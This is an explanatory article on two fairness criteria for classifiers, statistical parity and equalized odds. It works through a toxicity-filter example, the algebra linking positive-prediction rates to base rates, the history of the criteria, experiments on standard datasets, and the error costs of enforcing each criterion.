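# Statistical parity and equalized odds: when groups may receive positive predictions at different rates

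## What do statistical parity and equalized odds each require?

Statistical parity and equalized odds are two tests of whether a classifier treats groups of people fairly. A classifier is a rule, now usually learned by a computer from past examples, that sorts cases into yes and no, such as a lender's model that approves or refuses applications. Statistical parity holds when the same share of every group receives a yes. Equalized odds holds when the classifier has the same error rates in every group, measured separately for cases that merit a yes and cases that merit a no. A classifier can pass either test and fail the other, and people who build, study and regulate classifiers disagree about which one to require.

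### One table for each group

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 comments that mention group A, of which 300 are toxic, and 1,000 that mention group B, of which 100 are toxic. In both groups, it catches 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Both tests start from a confusion matrix for each group, a two-by-two table that counts comments by whether they are toxic and whether the filter flags them.

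| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A:** toxic | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| not toxic | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| all | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |
| **Group B:** toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| not toxic | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| all | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

A flag is the filter's positive prediction. In group A, the 240 toxic comments it flags are true positives, and the 60 it misses are false negatives. The 70 harmless comments it flags are false positives, and the 630 it doesn't flag are true negatives. The following five rates differ only in which counts they use as numerator and denominator.

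| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | toxic ÷ all | 30% | 10% |
| Positive-prediction rate (q) | flagged ÷ all | 31% | 17% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | toxic and flagged ÷ toxic | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | harmless but flagged ÷ harmless | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | toxic and flagged ÷ flagged | 77% | 47% |

The TPR and the PPV are easy to mix up because both have the 240 correct flags as their numerator. The TPR divides them by the 300 toxic comments, and the PPV by the 310 flagged comments. The difference matters in group B, where the filter is exactly as good at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. This is because group B has 900 harmless comments that the filter could flag by mistake and only 100 toxic ones that it could flag correctly.

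### The two criteria

Write Y for the true label (1 if the comment is toxic, 0 if not), Ŷ for the prediction (1 for a flag) and G for the group that the comment mentions. Statistical parity is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B),

where the bar means "given that". In words, the probability of a flag is the same whichever group the comment mentions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put the same condition in terms of who ends up on the receiving end: the people who get a positive classification should have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. Half of the 2,000 comments mention group A, so under statistical parity half of the flagged ones would too. In fact 310 of the 480 do.

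Equalized odds takes two equations, one for each true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The first line makes the TPRs equal and the second makes the FPRs equal. The filter satisfies both, at 80% and 10%.

Statisticians write the two criteria more compactly as statements about independence. Statistical parity is Ŷ ⊥ G, meaning that the prediction is independent of the group. Equalized odds is Ŷ ⊥ G | Y, meaning that the prediction is independent of the group given the true label. A comment picked at random from the 2,000 has a 24% chance of having been flagged. If it mentions group A, the chance is 31%, so prediction and group are not independent. Among toxic comments, however, the chance is 80% whichever group they mention, as equalized odds requires. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) note in *Prediction-Based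 Decisions and Fairness* that equalized odds is statistical parity applied separately within each true label, here the toxic comments and the harmless ones.

A weaker condition, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, keeps only the first of the two equations. The TPR must match across groups, but the FPR may differ.

Neither statistical parity nor equalized odds implies the other. The filter above satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its positive-prediction rates are 31% and 17%, so it fails statistical parity. The admissions example in Google's *Fairness*, a page of an online course, shows the reverse. A university's model accepts 16 of 80 majority candidates and 4 of 20 minority candidates, which is 20% of each group, so statistical parity holds. Among the qualified candidates, though, it accepts 16 of 35 from the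 majority (46%) and 4 of 15 from the minority (27%), so the TPRs differ and equalized odds fails. The FPRs are equal at zero because the model accepts no unqualified candidates. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the widely used Fairlearn toolkit, is therefore mistaken when it describes equalized odds as stricter than statistical parity. Its reason is that equalized odds requires equal error rates in addition to independence from the group. Satisfying either criterion also doesn't make a classifier useful, since a filter that never flags anything satisfies both.

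### Which cells each criterion uses

Statistical parity depends only on the bottom line of each group's table, which shows 310 of 1,000 comments flagged in group A and 170 of 1,000 in group B. It doesn't matter how many of the flagged comments are toxic. Equalized odds depends on the toxic and harmless lines, each taken separately. The filter flags 240 of 300 toxic comments and 70 of 700 harmless ones in group A, and 80 of 100 and 90 of 900 in group B. Equal opportunity uses only the toxic line. None of the three criteria depends on the wording of the comments or how the filter works. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they require only the joint distribution of prediction, group and true label. With two groups and yes-or-no labels, that distribution is given by the eight inner cells, four for each group.

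Only equalized odds and equal opportunity need labels. An outsider can check statistical parity by knowing how many comments from each group the filter processed and how many it flagged. To check equalized odds, someone must also decide which of the 2,000 comments are toxic, including the 1,520 that the filter let through. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, argue that comparing error rates suits cases where reliable ground truth exists, while comparing positive-prediction rates is appealing where the only labels are past human decisions that nobody trusts. Sometimes the labels are impossible to obtain. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of pretrial detention, where a court can never observe whether the people it detained would have committed a crime if released.

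Many classifiers give each case a score, then predict positive if the score is above some cutoff. Each cutoff produces its own table of predictions against true labels, which is why Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines both criteria "at a threshold". A classifier could satisfy equalized odds with a cutoff of 0.5 and violate it at 0.8. A stronger condition requires the score itself to be independent of the group given the true label. Hardt and colleagues point out that any cutoff shared by all groups then yields a classifier that satisfies equalized odds.

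### When a yes is bad news

A "positive" prediction can be good or bad for the person it concerns. In lending, it is usually "will repay", which leads to a loan the applicant wants. In moderation, it is a flag, which may lead a platform to hide or delete a comment when the writer wants it kept. The effect can also vary for the same prediction. Chouldechova studies scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and notes that a high-risk label leads to a stricter penalty in some settings, while in others officials use it to direct help towards reducing the risk.

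If every yes is renamed a no, for labels and predictions alike, a classifier that passed statistical parity or equalized odds still passes it. A classifier that passed equal opportunity may no longer pass. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, so an equal TPR means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Applied unchanged to the filter, the formula equalizes the share of toxic comments that the filter catches. That matters to the people whom the comments attack, but it does nothing for someone whose harmless comment about group A is removed. For that person, the condition that corresponds to equal opportunity is an equal FPR.

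Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, call this reversal a frequent source of confusion. They also use lending as their example, where many models predict default and so treat the bad outcome as the positive one. Readers therefore need to know which outcome counts as positive before they can interpret a claim about false positives.

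### Other names for the same things

Several research communities arrived at these criteria separately, and the vocabulary is a mess.

| Criterion | Other names |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | demographic parity, independence, group fairness, equal acceptance rates |
| Equalized odds | separation, error rate balance, conditional procedure accuracy, avoiding disparate mistreatment |
| Equal opportunity | equality of opportunity, equal true positive rates, equal false negative rates |

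"Disparate mistreatment" is Zafar and colleagues' term for any difference between groups in misclassification rates. They list five such rates, and avoiding disparate mistreatment is equivalent to equalized odds only when the rates in question are the FPR and the false negative rate (one minus the TPR). Some writers also use "disparate impact" for a failure of statistical parity. In US law, where the phrase comes from, it refers to a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, with no need to show intent, and the legal test differs from the statistical one. "Predictive parity" means equal PPV, which is a different criterion from both statistical parity and equalized odds. The filter fails it, with PPVs of 77% and 47%.

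### Where the criteria came from

Most of this is older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, and the tests that employers and universities used to select people immediately came under suspicion. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) gave one of the earliest formal definitions of bias in such tests, in a study of whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students. It defined a test as biased against a group if its predictions for that group are consistently too low, and biased in the group's favour if they are consistently too high.

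*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes the definitions that followed Cleary's. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's definition ignored how error rates differ when groups have different base rates. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. The filter fails this requirement too, since it flags 31 comments for every 30 toxic ones in group A and 17 for every 10 in group B. The same year, Richard Darlington set out four rival definitions in terms of correlations. One requires zero correlation between group and test score, which is a slightly weaker form of statistical parity. Another requires zero correlation between them once the true outcome is held fixed, which is a correspondingly weaker form of equalized odds.

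Cole's *Bias in Selection* (1972) compared six models of fair selection. The "quota model" fixed each group's share of the places in advance. The "equal opportunity model", which Cole recommended, gave applicants who could succeed the same chance of selection whatever their group. Its formula is the same one that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016. In Cole's example, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competed for 100 places. A given test score predicted the same later performance in both groups, but the minority group's average score was lower. Selecting the applicants with the highest predicted performance admitted 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority. The equal opportunity model admitted 16.4% of the minority group and about 21% of the majority, including 32% of the potentially successful applicants in each group.

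In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal TPRs and equal true negative rates, which is full equalized odds. They rejected it, but Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in their reasoning. Petersen and Novick thought the condition could hold only if the groups had equal base rates, and the filter, with base rates of 30% and 10%, is a counterexample. The search for a formula mostly stopped after 1976. Researchers had not agreed on a definition, and several had concluded that the choice was a matter of values that statistics could not settle.

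Computer scientists took the subject up again around 2010, at first mostly through statistical parity. Dwork and colleagues gave the criterion its now standard statement in 2011, but argued that it was not enough because it protects groups and can still leave individuals treated very unfairly. Hardt and colleagues named and defined equalized odds in October 2016, objecting to statistical parity partly because it rules out even a classifier that makes no mistakes when base rates differ. Zafar and colleagues independently reached an equivalent condition at about the same time.

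## Why does equalized odds allow different positive-prediction rates?

Equalized odds requires a classifier to flag toxic comments at the same rate in every group, and harmless comments at the same rate in every group, but it doesn't require the groups to have the same proportion of toxic comments. The filter in the running example flags 80% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. Of the 1,000 comments about group A, 300 are toxic, compared with 100 of the 1,000 about group B. More of group A's comments therefore have an 80% chance of being flagged, so group A gets more flags.

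### The gap identity

Some of a group's flags land on toxic comments and the rest land on harmless ones. The share of the group that is both toxic and flagged is p × TPR, and the share that is harmless and flagged is (1 − p) × FPR. Adding them gives the positive-prediction rate:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

By the law of total probability, the overall chance of an event is the average of its chances in separate cases, weighted by how common each case is. The positive-prediction rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31 for group A and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 for group B.

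The equation holds for every classifier, fair or not. Collecting the terms that contain p makes it easier to read:

q = FPR + p × J

Here J is Youden's index, which is TPR minus FPR. It is zero for a classifier whose predictions carry no information about the true label and one for a perfect classifier. The filter's J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A non-toxic comment has a 10% chance of being flagged, and a toxic comment's chance is 70 percentage points higher. A group's positive-prediction rate is therefore 10% plus 0.7 times its base rate, which is 10% + 21% = 31% for group A and 10% + 7% = 17% for group B.

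If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same FPR and the same J. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's cancels the FPR and leaves

q(A) − q(B) = J × (p(A) − p(B))

For the filter, this is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the gap between 31% and 17%. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo derive the same equation in *Fairness Metrics* (2020). It extends to any number of groups, because under equalized odds every group's positive-prediction rate is the same linear function of its base rate. If the filter also checked comments about a third group, with a base rate of 20% and the same error rates, it would flag 24% of them.

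People who favour equalized odds usually don't regard this gap as a flaw. *Classification* treats people with the same true label as having an equal claim to acceptance. If a larger share of one group has the label with the stronger claim, a decision maker can argue that it is right to accept a larger share of that group. Hardt and colleagues allow the prediction to depend on the group, but only through the true label. Learning that a comment mentions group A raises the chance that the filter flagged it from 24% to 31%, but only because it raises the chance that the comment is toxic from 20% to 30%. This argument assumes that the labels are right.

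### The gap is compulsory

When base rates differ between groups and J (TPR minus FPR) is not zero, equalized odds requires different positive-prediction rates. The gap equals J times the difference in base rates. For example, with base rates of 30% in group A and 10% in group B, a filter with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups flags 31% of group A and 17% of group B, a gap of 14 percentage points. An operator who wants a smaller gap must either accept a lower J or let at least one error rate differ between the groups.

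All five filters below satisfy equalized odds, and they face the same base rates of 30% and 10%.

| Filter | TPR | FPR | J | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at random | 24% | 24% | 0 | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 0.3 | 29% | 23% | 6 points |
| Running example | 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 31% | 17% | 14 points |
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 32% | 14% | 18 points |
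| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

As the filter becomes more accurate, it moves further from statistical parity. A perfect filter flags exactly the toxic comments, so the gap between the groups' flag rates equals the full 20-point gap between their base rates. Hardt and colleagues cite as an advantage of equalized odds that more accurate predictors satisfy it more easily. When base rates differ, greater accuracy makes statistical parity harder to satisfy.

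Since J can't be more than 1, the gap can't be more than the base-rate gap. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove this for classifiers built on representations, the numerical summaries that a neural network computes from raw data before it makes a prediction. If the summaries of positive cases have the same distribution in both groups, and so do those of negative cases, then every classifier built on them satisfies equalized odds and has a gap in positive-prediction rates no larger than the perfect classifier's. Zhao and colleagues describe this as achieving equalized odds while preserving the parity gap "for free", which is a little generous because their benchmark is the gap in the labels. A classifier that starts close to statistical parity can end up much further from it once its error rates are equal across groups.

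The limit also lets outsiders detect some violations without seeing any error rates. If positive-prediction rates differ by more than base rates do, the classifier violates equalized odds. Garg and colleagues give an invented example that shows this, although they use it for another purpose. In it, 40 of 60 applicants in an orange group and 20 of 40 in a blue group would repay a loan. The lender's model predicts repayment for 36 orange applicants (60%) and 12 blue ones (30%). The gap is 30 points, but with base rates of 67% and 50%, equalized odds allows at most 17. The error rates are indeed unequal, with TPRs of 70% and 40% and FPRs of 40% and 20%. (The paper's text swaps the two FPRs, but its counts are clear.) A classifier can pass this check and still have very unequal error rates.

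### When both criteria can hold

Suppose a platform wants its filter to satisfy both criteria. Statistical parity makes the left side of the gap identity zero, which leaves

J × (p(A) − p(B)) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either the base rates are equal or J = 0, which means that TPR = FPR. Garg and colleagues give this proof for yes-or-no predictions, and Mitchell and colleagues credit the textbook that includes *Classification* with a version that also covers scores.

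If base rates are equal, equalized odds guarantees statistical parity, because the right side of the identity is then zero. Even then, statistical parity doesn't guarantee equalized odds. For example, suppose two groups each have 300 toxic comments per 1,000, and a filter flags 310 comments per 1,000 in each. In one group it catches 240 toxic comments and flags 70 harmless ones, while in the other it catches 100 and flags 210. Statistical parity holds, but the TPRs are 80% and 33%. Measured base rates are rarely exactly equal, but small differences between them create only small gaps in positive-prediction rates under equalized odds. With base rates of 30% and 29%, the gap for the filter in the running example would be 0.7 percentage points.

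If TPR = FPR, the filter flags toxic and harmless comments at the same rate, so a flag carries no information about whether a comment is toxic. This is true of filters that flag everything, nothing or a random 24% of comments. It would also be true of a filter that flagged every comment posted on Tuesdays, provided that toxicity didn't vary with the day of the week.

In this case q, TPR and FPR are equal. A platform that met both criteria and still flagged 31% of comments would flag 31% of the harmless ones, up from 10%. A lender that raised its approval rate would approve people who won't repay at that same higher rate.

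A third requirement, calibration, is that a score means the same thing in every group. When base rates differ, calibration also conflicts with statistical parity and with equalized odds, except that a perfect score satisfies both calibration and equalized odds.

### Statistical parity with one equal error rate

The proof requires both conditions of equalized odds, equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. Equal opportunity allows false-positive rates to differ, so it is compatible with statistical parity.

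Suppose the platform keeps the TPR at 80% in both groups and raises group B's flags from 170 to 310 per 1,000, to match group A. The filter catches only 80 toxic comments about group B, so the other 230 flags must fall on harmless comments. Group B's FPR rises from 10% to 25.6% (230 of 900), while group A's stays at 10%. Statistical parity and equal opportunity now both hold, but more people who write harmless comments about group B have them flagged.

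The platform could choose a lower common positive-prediction rate, but catching 80% of group A's toxic comments takes 240 flags, so the rate must be at least 24%. At that rate, group A's FPR would have to be zero, and the platform would still flag 160 harmless comments about group B.

If a classifier is better than chance and has equal TPRs and equal FPRs across two groups, the group with the lower base rate will have the lower positive-prediction rate. If that group's TPR can't change, raising its positive-prediction rate to the other group's level requires raising its FPR. In lending, the extra false positives are applicants who are approved and go on to default. Some would see approving them as helping the group, and others as harming it.

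### The same trade-off as a picture

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, turn this algebra into diagrams. They work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, and they wanted to know what can be missed when profiling systems are checked by comparing positive-prediction rates, as Dutch institutions often do.

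The paper's example is an invented bank that receives 8,000 mortgage applications and uses a classifier to preselect the ones worth investigating. A positive prediction means "likely to repay on time", which is good for the applicant. Of the 6,000 older and more established applicants, called the experienced workforce, 2,000 (33%) repay on time. Of the 2,000 applicants in the young workforce, 200 (10%) do. The paper presents three pairs of classifier settings, or operating points, called A, B and C, and later adds a fourth, D.

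| Operating point | TPR: experienced | TPR: young | FPR: experienced | FPR: young | Preselected: experienced | Preselected: young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 34% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 10% | 25.6% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 45% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% |

Point A satisfies both criteria but is useless because applicants who will repay have the same 30% chance of preselection as those who won't. Point B satisfies equalized odds. Its J is 0.4 and the base-rate gap is 23.3 points, so the identity gives a 9.3-point gap in preselection rates in favour of the experienced group. Point C satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity, but 460 of the 600 young applicants the bank preselects won't repay, compared with 400 of the 1,800 experienced ones. Point D satisfies statistical parity and has equal FPRs, so the TPRs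 have to differ. Among applicants who would repay, the chance of preselection is 45% for experienced applicants and 80% for young ones.

To draw this, Bargh and colleagues plot FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical one, so that a classifier's results for one group are a single point. Equalized odds holds when both groups have the same point. They then rearrange the equation for q:

TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + q/p

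For a given group and a given positive-prediction rate, this is a downward-sloping straight line. Every classifier that preselects 30% of the experienced applicants lies on the same line, however accurate it is. The slope depends only on the base rate. It is −2 for the experienced group and −9 for the young group, whose base rate is lower. Changing q only moves the line up or down.

Under statistical parity, both groups' points lie on lines with the same q. The lines have different slopes, so they cross only once. Setting FPR and TPR both equal to q satisfies both equations, so the lines cross at (q, q). To satisfy equalized odds as well, the groups must share a point, and this is the only point on both lines. It lies on the diagonal TPR = FPR, where classifiers are uninformative.

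An ROC curve shows the TPR and FPR that a scoring model achieves at every possible cutoff. A good model's curve lies well above the diagonal. If the model ranks applicants equally well in both groups, the same curve applies to both. With q fixed at 30%, the young group's steeper line meets the curve further to the right and higher up than the other group's line, so young applicants have both a higher TPR and a higher FPR. Giving each group its own cutoff in this way achieves statistical parity.

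Alternatively, the bank can use a single point on the curve for both groups. If it chooses the point where it preselects 30% of the experienced applicants, the FPR is about 8%. The young group's line must then shift down to pass through the same point, and its preselection rate drops to roughly 15%. Equalized odds holds but statistical parity fails, even though the model is equally good for both groups and applies the same cutoff to everyone.

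Dutch auditors who see only the preselection rates can't tell whether a classifier has equal error rates across groups. The error rates may be very different when the preselection rates are equal, as at points C and D, or equal when the preselection rates differ, as at point B. Knowing the base rates isn't enough either, because the equation for q still has two unknowns, TPR and FPR. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors look for a difference in base rates before they draw conclusions from a difference in positive-prediction rates. This is sensible, but it assumes that somebody has labels good enough to estimate the base rates.

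### Scores and near misses

The results so far cover yes-or-no predictions and criteria that hold exactly, but real systems often use scores and satisfy criteria only approximately. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) deals with both cases. Its main result is that, whatever finite list of fairness criteria a model satisfies, two groups whose data differ can still differ in some way that none of the criteria measures.

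Their starting point is a version of the gap identity that doesn't assume equal error rates. For yes-or-no predictions it reduces to

q(A) − q(B) = p(A) × (TPR gap) + (1 − p(A)) × (FPR gap) + (p(A) − p(B)) × J(B)

where each gap is group A's rate minus group B's, and J(B) is Youden's index in group B. The first two terms come from unequal error rates. The last is what remains under equalized odds. This makes it possible to ask how much of an observed gap comes from base rates. In the loan example of Garg and colleagues, with the orange group as A, the 30-point gap breaks down into 20 points from the TPRs, 6.7 from the FPRs and 3.3 from the base rates. The split depends on which group comes first. With the groups swapped, base rates account for 5 points instead of 3.3. Either way, most of the gap comes from unequal error rates.

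At the bank's point C, statistical parity holds because the difference in base rates offsets the difference in false positive rates (FPR). With the experienced group as A, the base-rate term is 0.233 × 0.444, or about 10.4 points in that group's favour, and the FPR term is 0.667 × (−0.156), or about 10.4 points against it.

Statistical parity, like equalized odds, has a stronger form that applies to the score itself. It requires the score to have the same distribution in both groups. If a score satisfies both stronger forms and base rates differ, the earlier proof shows that TPR equals FPR at every cutoff. Positives and negatives then have the same distribution of scores, so the score carries no information about the label. The same is true of any set of features, so no model built on features that satisfy both criteria can predict the label.

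However, checking a handful of cutoffs can't establish either stronger criterion. If a score can take infinitely many values, two groups can match at every cutoff on any finite list and still differ at others. An auditor who finds equal error rates at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 has tested only three of the classifiers that the score could produce.

The bound on near misses is probably the most useful part for practitioners. Write ε for the size of the gap in positive-prediction rates and ρ for the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, ignoring signs. Then in each group

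J ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p(A) − p(B)|

The proof rearranges the longer identity so that the base-rate term, (p(A) − p(B)) × J(B), equals the gap in q minus the two error-rate terms. Those two terms add up to a weighted average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, with weights p(A) and 1 − p(A), so their sum is at most ρ in size. The base-rate term is therefore at most ε + ρ in size, and dividing by the base-rate gap gives the bound for group B. Swapping the groups gives the bound for group A.

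Suppose a regulator lets groups' positive-prediction rates and error rates each differ by up to 2 percentage points. If the base rates are 30% and 10%, J can be at most (0.02 + 0.02) / 0.2 = 0.2. A filter at this limit might catch 30% of toxic comments while flagging 10% of harmless ones, which few platforms would want. If the base rates are 30% and 28%, the limit is 2, which has no effect because J never exceeds 1. The same tolerances can therefore severely restrict a classifier or not restrict it at all, depending on the base rates.

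The filter in the running example sits exactly on the bound, with ε = 0.14, ρ = 0 and J = 0.7, as does every classifier that satisfies equalized odds and is at least as good as chance. Matsui Smola and Smola show that a classifier can move down the line if its operator ignores it for a random share of cases. If the filter checked only half the comments and let the rest through, its TPR would be 40%, its FPR 5%, its J 0.35 and its gap 7 points. The line runs up to the highest J that any classifier can reach with exactly equal error rates. Past that point, a better J in one group requires unequal error rates, and each extra point of J widens the gaps by more than it does along the line.

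They also derive a minimum error for classifiers that satisfy equalized odds. The share of wrong predictions is at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − ε / |p(A) − p(B)|)

where p is the base rate of both groups together. For the running example this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.14/0.2) = 6%. The filter actually gets 12% wrong, or 240 of 2,000 comments, so the bound isn't tight here. But it does show what a small gap means when error rates are equal. As the gap shrinks to zero, the minimum error rises to 20%, which is what a filter that never flags anything would get. An operator who reports equal error rates, very different base rates and almost equal positive-prediction rates is describing a classifier that barely works.

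### Experiments on income and reoffending data

Matsui Smola and Smola ran experiments on three datasets that are standard in fairness research.

| Dataset | Outcome predicted | Groups compared | Base-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | men and women | 19.9 points |
| COMPAS | reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 13.2 points |
| ACS | income | white and non-white Californians, 2018 | 8.6 points |

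Adult is a collection of income records that researchers have long used as a benchmark. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data to study the COMPAS risk score used in US courts. The ACS data come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

One experiment tested how many checks it takes to capture the difference between two groups' data, where each check compares an average between the groups. The researchers based the checks on the most informative directions in the pooled data, without looking at how the groups differed. Leaving no more than 10% of the difference undetected (on a squared scale) took 12 checks on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on ACS. A single check designed around the known difference left about 0.6%, 2% and 4% undetected, which was no more than noise. A few generic checks can therefore miss much of what one targeted check would find. However, the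 experiment measured differences in the input data, which may or may not matter for a particular decision.

The other experiments concerned the bound on J. The researchers randomly split each dataset ten times into training, validation and test rows. They trained three existing types of fair encoder, which are models that learn to summarise each person's data while hiding the group, and repeated the training with different weights on fairness. They then fitted a simple classifier to each set of summaries and plotted its J against ε + ρ on the test rows. Every point fell below the line, but as the researchers point out, this is not evidence for the theorem, because the bound follows from algebra and holds on any set of rows. Most of the points were well below the line, which means those classifiers had larger gaps than their predictive power required.

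To see how close a classifier can get, the researchers used a linear program to find the best possible rules based on a score. The rules could use a different, partly random cutoff in each group. The scores came from gradient-boosted trees for Adult and ACS and from a neural network for COMPAS. The table lists the highest J that any cutoff on the score reached in each group, from lower to higher. The last column is the lower J times the base-rate gap. By the gap identity, this product equals the difference in positive-prediction rates at that J under exact equalized odds.

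| Dataset | Best J, harder group to predict | Best J, easier group to predict | Gap in positive-prediction rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.633 | 0.730 | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS | 0.306 | 0.369 | 4.0 points |
| ACS | 0.636 | 0.644 | 5.5 points |

In all 30 combinations of dataset and split, the most informative rule with equal error rates had exactly the J of the group that was harder to predict. Equalized odds left that group's J unchanged and lowered the other group's J to match. The easier group lost hardly any J on ACS, where the score was almost equally good for both groups, but about a sixth on COMPAS. The gap in positive-prediction rates, by contrast, is smallest on COMPAS, even though the base rates there differ more than on ACS, because no rule on COMPAS predicts well.

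These rules have exactly equal error rates only on the rows the researchers used to fit them. On the test rows, the combined gap ε + ρ was 1.09 times the line's prediction on Adult, 1.005 times on ACS and 1.87 times on COMPAS. Sampling noise could explain all three results under the researchers' main measure, which treats the ten fitted rules as one randomly chosen rule. But they adopted that measure after seeing the figures. Under the alternative, which averages the ten rules, the excess on Adult and COMPAS is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). On COMPAS, a rule with 2.4 times the predicted gap would still have passed the main test, so with 5,278 defendants the experiment is too small to show whether equal error rates carry over to new cases.

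## What does it take to enforce each criterion, and what does it cost?

An operator can enforce either criterion by changing the training data, the training process, or the way a finished model's scores are turned into decisions. The last option, called post-processing, is the easiest to understand because it changes only the cutoffs, not the model.

### Moving along an ROC curve

Suppose the filter gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, and the platform flags every comment above a cutoff. As the platform lowers the cutoff, the TPR and the FPR both rise from zero to 100%. Plotting the two rates against each other at every cutoff gives the filter's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

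The slope of the curve shows how much the TPR rises for each point of FPR as the cutoff is lowered. Suppose that in both groups, a slightly lower cutoff raises the TPR by 2 points and the FPR by 1 point. In group A, with 300 toxic and 700 harmless comments, this adds 6 correct flags and 7 wrong ones. In group B, with 100 toxic and 900 harmless comments, it adds 2 correct flags and 9 wrong ones. The added flags are right 46% of the time in group A and 18% in group B, purely because the base rates differ.

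We assume that the filter ranks comments equally well in both groups, so they share one curve. The counts are per 1,000 comments at three cutoffs on that curve.

| Cutoff | TPR | FPR | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 63% | 7% | 24% | 13% | 160 | 101 |
| Original | 80% | 10% | 31% | 17% | 130 | 110 |
| Lenient | 85% | 17% | 38% | 24% | 166 | 170 |

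Using any one of these cutoffs for both groups satisfies equalized odds. To get statistical parity, the platform can use the strict cutoff for group A and the lenient one for group B, which flags 24% of each. In practice it would rank each group's comments separately and flag the top 24%. This requires only the scores and the group each comment mentions, not labels.

### Who gains and who loses under statistical parity

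A rate of 24% keeps the total number of flags at 480, so the platform's moderators have as much work as before, but the flags are distributed differently across the groups.

| | Original cutoff for both groups | 24% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: toxic comments flagged | 240 | 190 |
| Group A: harmless comments flagged | 70 | 50 |
| Group B: toxic comments flagged | 80 | 85 |
| Group B: harmless comments flagged | 90 | 155 |
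| Total errors | 240 | 330 |

The platform has moved 70 flags from group A to group B. Of the flags it removed, 50 were correct, compared with only 5 of those it added. It now catches 45 fewer toxic comments and flags 45 more harmless ones, a total of 90 extra errors.

It is hard to say which group parity favours. People who write harmless comments about group A get 20 fewer flags, but 50 more toxic comments about the group stay up. Five more toxic comments about group B are flagged, but people who write harmless comments about the group get 65 more flags. If most people discussing group B are its members, parity makes moderation considerably harsher for them.

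Equalized odds does not minimize errors either. A platform that only wanted to do that would keep the original cutoff for group A and use the strict one for group B, making 231 errors instead of 240. That would widen the gap in positive-prediction rates to 18 points and leave up more of the toxic comments about group B.

### The minimum number of errors

A better filter would reduce the cost of statistical parity, but only up to a point. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that whenever statistical parity holds, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

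error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |p(A) − p(B)|

If the filter flags 240 comments in a group that has 300 toxic ones, it misses at least 60. If it flags 240 in a group that has 100 toxic ones, at least 140 of those flags are wrong. So a group's error rate is at least the distance between its positive-prediction rate and its base rate. Under statistical parity, both groups have the same positive-prediction rate. Its distances from their base rates of 30% and 10% add up to at least 20 points, so the two groups' error rates do too.

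Under statistical parity, the filter's error rates are 16% and 17%, which add up to 33 points. With a perfect score, the platform could reduce that sum to its minimum of 20 points by leaving 60 toxic comments about group A unflagged and flagging 140 harmless ones about group B. Under equalized odds, a perfect score would produce no errors.

If the platform tolerates a gap in positive-prediction rates, the minimum falls by the size of that gap, so a 5-point tolerance lowers it from 20 points to 15. Under equalized odds, the gap in positive-prediction rates is J times the base-rate gap, so the minimum is (1 − J) times the base-rate gap, or 6 points in the running example. This minimum is zero only for a perfect classifier, although Zhao and colleagues write that the bound vanishes under equalized odds.

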